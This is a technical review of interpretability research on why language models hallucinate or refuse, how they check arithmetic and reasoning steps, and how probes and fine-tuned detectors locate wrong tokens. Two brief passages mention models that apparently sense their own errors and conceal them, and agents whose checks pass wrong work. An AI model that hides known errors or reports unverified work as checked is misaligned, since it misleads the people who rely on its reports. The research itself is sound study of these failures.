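Removing the unknown-name direction provides the best evidence that the model normally uses it, because turning a feature up required very large changes. The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, and its effects were erratic. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unmodified model invented "Berlin, Germany". The model declined to answer with the unknown-name feature at strengths of 200 to 400, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player.

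Results were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, turning up the known-name feature did not reduce refusals. In the larger Gemma, the top unknown-name feature reduced attention to the name significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, though the second-best feature did so in nine.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features using autoencoders trained on the base model, the version before chat training. The base model therefore already distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names, and chat training seems to have linked this distinction to refusals.

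### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers tested the model with an apparently invented name, Michael Batkin. When they gave it the start of a sentence about the sport he plays, without the usual chat format, it guessed "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a question in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

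The attribution graph for the apology has three main parts. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. The words "Michael Batkin" activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. The word "sport" activates features that promote naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

If the question is about Michael Jordan, his name activates features specific to him. These activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. With the refusal suppressed, the features for Jordan and sports lead the model to answer "Basketball". According to this account, the model refuses by default and answers only when something in the question seems familiar enough.

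Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing features in the original model. Turning up the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made Haiku name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Turning them down in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But turning up the "unknown name" features in the Jordan question was not enough to cause a refusal, and the changes that did work had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. The experiments show that these features can change an answer, but because they were run on individual prompts, they don't measure how often the features determine it.

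### A familiar name with a missing fact

The default refusal depends on whether a name is familiar, which does not reliably indicate whether the model has a particular fact. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, it answered that it could not name one with confidence.

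A simplified calculation illustrates the difference. Let the activity of the "can't answer" features be

$$c = \max(0,\ 2 + u - k)$$

where 2 is the default push from the chat format, $u$ is the activity of the "unknown name" features and $k$ is the activity of the "known answer" features. Suppose the model refuses whenever $c$ is above 1. The numbers below are made up, but the responses are those that Haiku gave.

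| Question about | $u$ | $k$ | $c$ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 1 | 0 | 3 | Refusal |
| Michael Jordan | 0 | 4 | 0 | Correct answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | False answer |

Lindsey and colleagues found that Karpathy's name weakly activated several of Haiku's "known answer" features, less than Jordan's did but enough to prevent a refusal. Haiku then produced the most plausible title it could. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, Haiku refused. None of the features were active for Batson, and turning them up made Haiku invent a paper.

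The features in Gemma 2 probably have the same weakness, because Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got two facts about it right. A film can therefore count as known even if the model can't name its screenwriter. Detecting such a gap requires a signal about the answer as well as the name. Ferrando and colleagues searched for one in the hidden state just before the answer, using only questions that the model did not refuse. In the chat version of an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the best single feature separated right from wrong answers, but only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature fires on passages about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

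### Answers that should rest on supplied text

A model summarising a document can make errors even when the document contains the necessary facts. ReDeEP, a method that Sun, Zang and colleagues introduced in 2024, explains such errors by the balance between two parts of the transformer. Some attention heads copy information from the source, while MLP layers add knowledge from training. If the MLPs contribute too much, that knowledge can override the document.

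Suppose a contract gives an end date of 2027, but the model has memorized an earlier version that ended in 2025. If the attention heads add 4 to the logit for "2027" and the MLPs add 5 to the logit for "2025", the model writes the outdated year. Halving the MLPs' contribution to 2.5 would make the model write "2027" instead. ReDeEP similarly weakens selected MLPs, and it also amplifies selected attention heads.

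Using the source and recalling stored knowledge are probably not cleanly divided between different parts of the model. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads also supply stored knowledge. In 30% of successful extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, they could read the link between subject and attribute directly from a head's weights. Amplifying a head could therefore strengthen the influence of a stored fact instead of the source.

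*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar explanation, in which hidden states drift towards words that often occur together in the training data. In one example, a prompt about a river contains the word "bank", but the words that the logit lens decodes shift from rivers to finance over successive layers. The method maps these words at each layer and links them by replacing words in the prompt and measuring how the output probabilities change.

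The main evidence for the quality of these maps is weak. Bhatia and colleagues turned the output of each interpretability method into a short explanation and had a language model grade how faithful it was. Their own method averaged 0.71 and the best alternative 0.59, on four models with about a billion parameters or fewer. But they gave the grader only the prompt, the model's answer, the correct answer and the explanation. Without the hidden states, the grader could assess whether an explanation was plausible but not whether it described what the model had computed.

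### Web agents that invent page elements

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested several of these tools on a more realistic task. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct operate live websites. At every step, the prompt contained a summary of the page, a list of available actions, and an instruction to choose from the list. Across 300 attempted tasks, 32.6% of the model's 2,071 actions were hallucinated, meaning they were not on the list. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the CarMax website, the model tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, although it could have clicked the "Shop" link.

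In hallucinated cases, the logit lens showed the later layers converging on words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". These are sensible things to look for on most websites, so the model seems to have followed a general strategy without checking it against the page.

Aghzal and colleagues then tried ReDeEP's remedy. The best of many combinations tripled the output of all attention heads in layer 22 and halved that of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of the hallucinated actions but made 2.4% of the valid ones invalid. Altering single components could cause errors, but these were mostly garbled strings, unlike the model's own hallucinations, which are fluent. ReDeEP's account does not seem to extend to this task, though the result does not refute it, because ReDeEP was designed for answers based on documents.

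Researchers also used activation patching on cases where the model had invented a "Search" element, adding noise to the hidden states for one part of the prompt at a time. Noise in the action list lowered the probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with 0.67 for noise in the task description. The list therefore influenced the choice of an element that was not on it, but the experiment did not identify what in the list was responsible. In about half of the valid steps, noise in the list did not change the model's choice, because the model had used the same element earlier and could copy it from its action history.

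Patching works best with two prompts that differ in only one detail. To create these pairs, Aghzal and colleagues took the valid action the model had chosen, removed it from the list, and reran the step. The model hallucinated in only 38% of these cases, and within one step the two runs were usually taking different actions on different pages.

A linear probe predicted hallucinated actions much better, with an AUROC of 0.80, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Steering with a probe's direction was also effective. It worked best slightly later, when the model starts to specify the page element, and there it corrected 85% of hallucinated actions and spoiled 7% of valid ones.

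However, the direction was partly tied to the prompt's layout. When the researchers presented the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format, the same steering corrected only 58%. Sparse autoencoders did not help explain what the direction represents, because the features that best separated hallucinated from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. The team could predict the error and often prevent it, but could not explain why the model made it.

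### How complete are these accounts?

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, across all the behaviours they studied. The successes include the questions about Jordan, Batkin and Karpathy. Even there, the graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they would miss an effect like the one in Gemma 2, where the unknown-name feature changes how much later attention heads attend to a name.

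Not all models refuse by default, either. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. All the refusals were on questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. On obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, the model was wrong about two thirds of the time and never refused. It seems to have reacted to signs that an event was recent rather than to a lack of facts. Kazei found no distinct feature for made-up answers and suggests that they come from the model's ordinary attempt to answer when the fact is missing. If so, Qwen3-1.7B answers by default, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refuses by default.

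Kazei also trained probes to predict, before the first word of the response, whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer. To test whether the probes used more than features of the question, such as its wording and topic, he compared them with classifiers trained only on those features. The probes were more accurate by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B the difference was 2.2 points, which is small enough to be noise.

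When Kazei pushed the hidden state towards refusal, Qwen and Gemma began every response with the opening of a refusal. But only about a third of Qwen's responses went on to refuse, and Kazei got the same share by forcing the opening words alone. The direction thus controls how Qwen's response begins more than whether the model treats the fact as missing. Ferrando and colleagues may have overcounted refusals in their Gemma 2 experiments, because they searched for typical refusal phrases. The problem is probably smaller there, since 87% of Gemma's openings became full refusals when Kazei pushed hard.

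Training may account for some of the differences between models. On two other sets of questions, probes were 21 to 25 points better than classifiers based on the question alone at predicting whether Llama's answers would be correct, a much larger margin than for Qwen. When Kazei tested a probe on a different dataset, it kept about 81% of its advantage for Llama, but the advantage collapsed for Qwen and Gemma. He points out that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. But Gemma 2's developers also used training data that encourage refusals, so such data cannot be the whole explanation.

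In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), two current commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, claimed to recognise a specific person for 14 to 20% of invented names. They also matched slightly misspelled names to the famous people whose names they resembled. In Gemma 2, by contrast, the unknown-name feature activates on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". False familiarity could switch off a default refusal, as Karpathy's name did in Haiku, but answers alone cannot show whether the two commercial models have this mechanism.

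## How does a model check a calculation or a reasoning step?

A sum contains everything needed to check it, whereas a model can't work out a fact it never learned. A model that reads "5 + 8 = 16" could calculate 13 and compare it with 16. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *The Validation Gap* that four small models mostly compare the numbers already in the text instead, even though all four can do the sum.

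The researchers wrote eight templates for simple word problems. Each prompt contains a problem (Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more), a worked solution, and the words "The above reasoning is", which the model completes with "valid", "invalid" or a synonym. Every problem adds two single-digit numbers with a two-digit sum. Some solutions have an error in the sum ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples"), and others in the final answer ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"). For each template and type of error, they generated 6,000 pairs, each with a faulty solution and its correct counterpart.

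### Finding the circuit

Activation patching measures a component's effect on the model's verdict in three runs. In the first, the model processes the faulty solution ("5 + 8 = 16"), and the component's activation is saved. In the second, the model processes the correct solution as usual. The third repeats the second but replaces the component's activation with the saved one. The component's effect is the change in $P$ from the second run to the third, where $P$ is the logit for "invalid" minus the logit for "valid".

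This is slow, because every component or connection needs its own third run, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 84,715 connections at each token position. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore used edge attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation of slopes that training also uses. For a connection that carries the activation $z$,

$$\text{estimated effect} = (z_{\text{faulty}} - z_{\text{correct}}) \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial z}$$

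where the slope $\partial P/\partial z$ comes from the run on the correct solution. Suppose a connection carries (1, 0) in the correct run and (1.5, 2) in the faulty one, and the slopes are 2 and 0.5. The estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The true effect might be 1.5 or 3, because the slopes can change as the activation moves from one value to the other.

The team ranked the connections by the size of this estimate and took the top 100 as a first guess at the circuit. They then added 20 at a time until the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour, with faithfulness between 99% and 101% when averaged over prompts. Faithfulness is the gap between the two answers' logits in the circuit as a percentage of the gap in the full model. If the gap is 5 in the model and 4.95 in the circuit, faithfulness is 99%.

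For each template, 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 53 connections appeared in all eight circuits for errors in the final answer, and 49 of these were also in the main circuit for errors in the sum. Those 49 alone recovered about 80% of the logit gap for either type of error. In the mathematical version of the same model, the shared connections recovered only 47%, so that version may use more separate connections for the two types of error.

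A circuit can have high faithfulness and still fail to explain the model's mistakes. Faithfulness is an average, so a score of 100% could come from one prompt at 150% and another at 50%. Bertolazzi and colleagues also built their circuits only from pairs that the model had judged correctly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Four published or automatically extracted circuits made the same choice as the model on 97 to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11 to 42% of those it got wrong. One circuit with a faithfulness of 96% reproduced 15% of the errors, and 75% after Zhang and colleagues restored some of the attention heads it had left out. The error-detection circuits could also omit whatever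 causes a model to miss an error, so explaining missed errors requires separate experiments.

### Heads that compare digits

Many of the important connections lead to attention heads in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. One of these heads, in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, attends strongly from each digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the sum's result when the two numbers match. When they differ, it does so only for the first digit, which still matches because every number in the test lies between 10 and 19. Bertolazzi and colleagues call such heads consistency heads and found some in all four models. They also found heads that respond instead when the numbers differ.

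Next-token training may be enough for a model to learn to compare expressions. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reports that models trained on synthetic data learn to encode whether two expressions agree, and that their next-token predictions become less certain when the expressions disagree.

If a model relies on consistency heads, it should miss an error that appears twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". The two numbers match, as they do in a correct solution. The team tested this on 1,000 pairs of faulty and correct solutions per template. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model rejected the faulty solution and accepted the correct one.

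| Model | Error in the sum | Error in the final answer | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61 | 59 | 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99 | 99 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88 | 86 | 12 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 90 | 89 | 41 |

Qwen-2.5-Math was almost perfect on single errors but worst on repeated ones, so a test with only single errors would have made it look very good at checking sums.

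To test whether the consistency heads affect the verdict, Bertolazzi and colleagues gave the models solutions with a repeated error and replaced the attention patterns of a few heads with patterns from a solution in which only the sum was wrong. Patching six heads in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and two to six in the other models, greatly improved error detection. However, the team also multiplied the pasted patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, which gave the patched heads much more influence than usual, since a head's attention weights normally add up to 1. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these heads can change the verdict, but weaker evidence of how much they normally contribute to it.

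### Computing a result without using it

When the prompt stopped at "5 + 8 =", all four models gave the right result every time, so an inability to add does not explain why they missed repeated errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the circuit for this calculation and found it mainly in the higher layers, above the consistency heads. Consistent with this, linear probes reliably recovered the correct result only from the higher layers. The "validation gap" in the paper's title is this separation between where the model checks a result and where it computes one. Because a transformer's layers run in order, a comparison in layer 12 cannot use a result that first becomes available in layer 20.

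The differences between models only partly fit this explanation. Phi-3-Mini caught the most repeated errors, and probes recovered the correct result from its middle layers better than from those of most other models. But the probes also had moderate success in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math, which caught the fewest.

The researchers ran a more direct test by making the result available in an earlier layer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they took the hidden state after layer 22 at the first digit of the written result and added it to the layer 1 hidden state at the second digit. The model predicts the second digit at the first digit's position, so this late hidden state should contain the correct digit, 3, even if the text has a 6. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on solutions where only the sum was wrong. Similar changes improved accuracy substantially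 in Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3-Mini, but less in Llama.

This supports the idea that timing is the problem, though the intervention may work simply by making the two written numbers look different. It adds traces of a 3 to the 6 in the sum, so that number no longer matches the 16 in the final answer, and the consistency heads could detect the mismatch. If so, the model now detects the error by comparing the two numbers and still does not check the sum.

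Models can also represent the correct result internally but give a wrong answer. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) used probes to read numbers from hidden states when models made arithmetic errors. The correct result was present at some point in 57% of errors in subtraction, 26% in multiplication and 94% in division. A separate detector could use this information even if the model does not. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes a detector that applies two probes to the final layer for each column of a sum. One estimates the last digit of the column's own total, and the other estimates the carry from the columns to its right. If the column is 7 + 8, its total ends in 5, so writing anything other than 5 without an incoming carry or 6 with one indicates an error.

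### How a reasoning model recognises a solution

The models in *The Validation Gap* judged solutions that someone else had written. Reasoning models also check their own attempts. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this using CountDown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 20, 14 and 40 can make 28 as 40 × 14 / 20. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and the right format. The trained model always writes one attempt after another and follows each with "(this works)" or a note such as "(not 28)".

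This regularity allowed the researchers to examine the hidden state just before each verdict. Linear probes distinguished successful from failed attempts with over 90% accuracy in most layers. The team then looked for MLP neurons whose outputs point in the same direction as the probe. In the later layers, many of these neurons promote either words such as "success" and "correctly" or failure words, often in Chinese, such as "failed" and "not enough". When the team switched off the neurons that promote success, the model's confidence in a correct solution fell, but it usually still accepted the solution.

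The attention heads had a larger effect. Lee, Sun and colleagues found that 33 of the 576 heads put at least a tenth of their attention on the target number in the prompt when an attempt succeeds. They tested these heads on 300 puzzles that the model had originally solved. With all 33 switched off, the model almost always failed to recognise a correct solution and went on searching. Switching off just three, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect and also deactivated most of the success neurons. When the researchers chose heads in other ways, they had to switch off between 8 and 17 to get the same result, so the three are critical but probably not the only heads that matter.

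Like the consistency heads, these heads seem to compare a written number with another number in the text. They do not check the calculation that produced the written number. A transcript in the paper happens to show this. The model had to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38, and it tried 87 − 38 − 3, which equals 46. But it wrote the working as "116 − 3 = 113", rejected the attempt because 113 is not 46, and never found the solution.

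Training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already there. When the researchers gave the original Qwen2.5-3B a few worked examples, switching off the 33 heads also disrupted its checking, but switching off only the three heads had less effect. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, they had to switch off 351 of 1,920 heads to disrupt checking. Even then, the model usually recovered after first labelling a correct solution as wrong, writing something like "Wait, 68 − 11 + 5 is 62 so that works."

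### Judging a step by its attribution graph

In CountDown, the model is given the number to look for, but most reasoning steps have no such reference point. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) introduced Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, which instead looks for signs of error in how the model computed a step. The researchers applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

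They first replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce the MLP's output using a small number of interpretable features. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active for any token. For every reasoning step, they built an attribution graph at the step's last token and kept the parts responsible for most of the influence on the output. They summarised each graph as a list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly they fire, how certain the output is and how densely the graph is connected. Finally, they trained a classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong.

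The test data consisted of the model's own solutions to Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The data excluded steps after the first error in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation on a wrong number counts as correct. The baselines included output statistics and probes on the hidden state averaged over the step. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

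| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classifier, trained on the same task | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Best baseline | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Linear probe | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Graph classifier, trained on Boolean only | – | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Graph classifier, trained on arithmetic only | 0.62 | – | 0.57 |
| Graph classifier, trained on GSM8K only | 0.46 | 0.55 | – |
| Graph classifier, trained on all three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

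The graph classifier did best on every task it was trained on, but errors are so rare that even at its best it would raise many false alarms. In the arithmetic task, 1.2% of the steps were wrong. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier would also flag 37% of the correct ones. In 1,000 steps, it would catch about 11 errors and raise about 366 false alarms.

The comparison with probes may also be too favourable to the graphs. The linear probe was barely better than guessing, and for two of the three tasks the best layer the team found was the token embeddings, before the model had done any processing. The Boolean data contained only about 250 wrong steps, very few for fitting a probe with 4,096 weights. A logistic regression on the graph measurements scored 0.90 on arithmetic and 0.74 on GSM8K, so the graphs' advantage does not depend on the decision trees, but it may come partly from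 the classifier having far fewer inputs than the probe.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the graphs as traces of a faulty computation, but one of their control experiments makes this doubtful for GSM8K. When they built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being checked, the AUROC was still 0.70. The classifier must then be predicting that an error is likely, perhaps because the problem is hard, rather than detecting one that has happened. On arithmetic, the AUROC rose from 0.86 before the step to 0.92 after it, so the finished step does add information there.

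The classifiers transferred poorly between tasks, as the table shows. One trained on arithmetic expressions was little better than guessing on word problems, which also involve arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different tasks produce different signs of error. Noisy labels could be another reason, because a larger language model labelled the GSM8K steps and the team checked a substantial part, but not all, of its labels by hand. In a sample from the other two tasks, that model agreed with human annotators on 84% of steps, but the agreement was only modest after correcting for chance.

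The causal evidence consists of two examples. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly found 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the step's graph contained a very active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. In the other example, strengthening a multiplication feature corrected a misread minus sign. These examples show that the graph can help researchers find a feature that affects the calculation. But one would expect suppressing multiplication to make a model add instead, and the researchers did not report how often such changes fix errors or break correct steps.

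### From templated sums to long reasoning

The models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied had at most 3.8 billion parameters and had to give a verdict immediately. Current reasoning models can write out a recalculation before they decide. The written result becomes a token that every layer can use from then on. This should have much the same effect as copying a hidden state from layer 22 to layer 1, so the validation gap is probably less of an obstacle for a model that recalculates. The gap may remain when a model doesn't write out a check of a step.

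Checking may also work differently for facts. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and then judge its own answers. It accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. The hidden state at the line break after an answer predicted which wrong answers Gemma would later reject, with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of stated confidence and other output measures. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer and restored only this hidden state, Gemma's ability to detect errors recovered. Gemma therefore seems to evaluate an answer as soon as it is complete, before being asked to judge it. This evaluation must draw on what the model has learned, because the text contains no second number to compare.

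It is less clear whether long reasoning produces a similar signal. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem would be wrong. The AUROC on new problems was 0.96 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. After only the first step, the Qwen probe scored 0.79, whereas a classifier using the words of that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors and conceal them, but a signal in the first step, before any mistake has appeared, is more naturally explained as a forecast based on the problem's difficulty. To control for difficulty, they compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Wrong solutions got clearly higher error scores in most of the ordinary models they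 tested but not in the reasoning model, though only 14 problems had both kinds of solution for that model.

A larger study found that hidden states added less, because much of the signal was also visible in the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in thinking mode, on hard mathematics problems. A probe on the hidden states predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.81 at both sizes. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracks, reached 0.78 and 0.77.

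Subhnil and colleagues also restarted the model from many points in each wrong solution to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In some solutions, success remained possible until one step made it very unlikely. At the usual 50% threshold, the larger model's probe classified 81% of these solutions as correct, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions that stayed recoverable throughout. A probe trained differently on the same hidden states missed more of the recoverable solutions instead, so it is risky to infer from a single probe which errors a model registers. Transcoder features were better than hidden states at distinguishing problems beyond the model's ability from those it failed because of a single step. This gives some support to Zhao and colleagues' approach, but the advantage over methods that don't use the model's internals was only about 0.05.

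*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model specifically to verify solutions can improve its checking. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten recent agents on command-line tasks and found that they attempted a check in over 99% of cases but detected only 61% of wrong solutions on average. When a check indicated an error, it was right 93% of the time, but only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. If agents rely on comparisons like those the consistency heads make, the errors they miss should tend to be ones that agree with something they wrote earlier. Researchers could test this by planting errors in an agent's work, some that agree with what it wrote earlier and some that don't.

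## How do detectors find the exact words or step that are wrong?

A single score for a long text doesn't tell the person correcting it which words to change. If a model writes "Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905", for example, that person needs to know that the year is wrong and should be 1903. Researchers mainly locate errors by scoring each token with a probe, fine-tuning a model to label tokens or quote passages, or comparing each word with the source that should support it.

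| Method | Input | Training labels | Desired output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probe | The hidden state of each token | Whether the token belongs to a false name, date or similar item | A probability for each token, high for "1905" |
| Fine-tuned labeller | The text, often with the question and a source | Whether each token is wrong, or a list of wrong passages | A mark on "1905", or the quotation "1905" |
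| Comparison with evidence | The text and its source | Which passages of the text are wrong | A mark on "1905" and a pointer to "1903" in the source |

### Scoring each token with a probe

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag false names, dates, citations and other entities while a model is still generating text. They chose entities over whole claims because an entity occupies specific tokens, so a probe can classify it as soon as it appears.

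To make the labels, the researchers had five models write long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one, and labelled it as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The last two labels counted as hallucinated. A person independently checked 50 of the entities and agreed with 84% of the labels. The researchers also planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 81% of these errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the correct entities it checked. The test data have the same kind of labels, so a probe's score partly measures its agreement with Claude.

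The linear probe is a logistic regression that gives each token $i$ a probability $p_i$, using its hidden state at a layer 95% of the way through the model. One difficulty is that labels often cover more than the error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, but every token has the label "hallucinated". Obeso and colleagues therefore minimised a mixture of two losses:

$$(1-\omega)\sum_i a_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_s \ell\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

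Here $\ell$ is the usual logistic loss, $y$ is the label, $s$ runs over the entities, and $a_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. The first sum trains the probe on every token. The second uses only the highest score in each entity, so its loss is low for a false entity if at least one token scores high, and for a correct entity only if every token scores low. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1.

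A second version of the probe also trains LoRA weights in the layers below it. These weights change the hidden states, so the LoRA probe is weaker evidence about what the original model represents. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test set | Best output statistic | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
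| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematical solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The LoRA probe caught 72% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact at a threshold that flagged 10% of the correct ones. Asking the models whether one of their sentences contained a hallucination worked fairly well for trivia (AUROC 0.81 to 0.89) but poorly for long answers (0.58 to 0.68).

The training data for these probes included trivia, so the TriviaQA row does not test transfer. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 of trivia-trained probes on trivia. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 below the long-answer probes on long answers. Long texts are therefore more useful training data, although they are much more expensive to label.

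The MATH evaluation does test transfer, because the training data contained no mathematical solutions. Obeso and colleagues took the highest token score in each solution and tested whether it predicted a wrong final answer. The probe may well have learned something more general than false entities, but this test doesn't show that it can find the wrong line of a calculation.

Han, Band and colleagues (2025) also tested probes on long texts in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, using open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Their probes performed about as well as methods that sample many answers, with up to 100 times less computation. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a nonlinear probe labels entity tokens better than a linear one. Lee and colleagues found that nonlinear probes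 had almost no advantage for whole answers, so single tokens may need a more flexible probe.

### Labelling tokens with a fine-tuned model

The detector in *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) takes the source, the question and the answer as one long input. It predicts 0 (supported) or 1 (hallucinated) for each answer token, and its training ignores the source and question tokens. A program then joins neighbouring tokens labelled 1 into spans.

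On RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported passages, Liu and colleagues' detector had an F1 of 0.77 for deciding whether an answer contained any hallucination but 0.53 for labelling individual tokens. LettuceDetect, an earlier detector of the same type, scored 0.79 and 0.62. Both need the relevant evidence in their input. On documents averaging 17,500 tokens, Liu and colleagues' detector, which can take in 32,000 tokens, had a recall of 0.55, compared with 0.06 for a detector limited to about 8,000.

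A fine-tuned model can also quote the passages that are wrong, and a program then searches for each quotation in the text. The search may fail if the model changes even one word. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, where four language models quoted the errors in mathematical solutions. They used another model to restore the original wording, which worked for 98% of the quotations.

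Min and colleagues then gave each token a label between 0 and 1 by taking a weighted average of the four models' judgments. If the models have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first two flag a token, its label is 0.7. A small model trained on these labels can mark errors in free text without dividing it into steps. On wrong solutions to the Math-500 problems, training raised the token F1 of Qwen3-0.6B from 0.10 to 0.64. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times larger, scored 0.55 without this training. The small detector also flagged about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 1% for an 8-billion-parameter version. These scores measure agreement with GPT-5 and o3, two stronger models that provided the reference labels.

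### Comparing each word with its source

*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) presents a detector that flags the wrong words in an answer and points to the relevant place in the source, which can help the reader see what is wrong. In one example, an answer states that a US disability law applies to employers with "twenty or more employees", but the source has "four to fifteen". The detector should flag "twenty" and point to "four to fifteen".

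One detector hides one token of the answer at a time and computes a vector for the gap, using the rest of the answer and the source. It then looks for the source token with the most similar vector. If the best match is poor, it flags the hidden token as hallucinated. Training raises the similarity for supported passages and lowers it for hallucinated ones. This requires labels for the hallucinated passages, which the RAGTruth dataset has, but not labels showing which source words support which parts of the answer.

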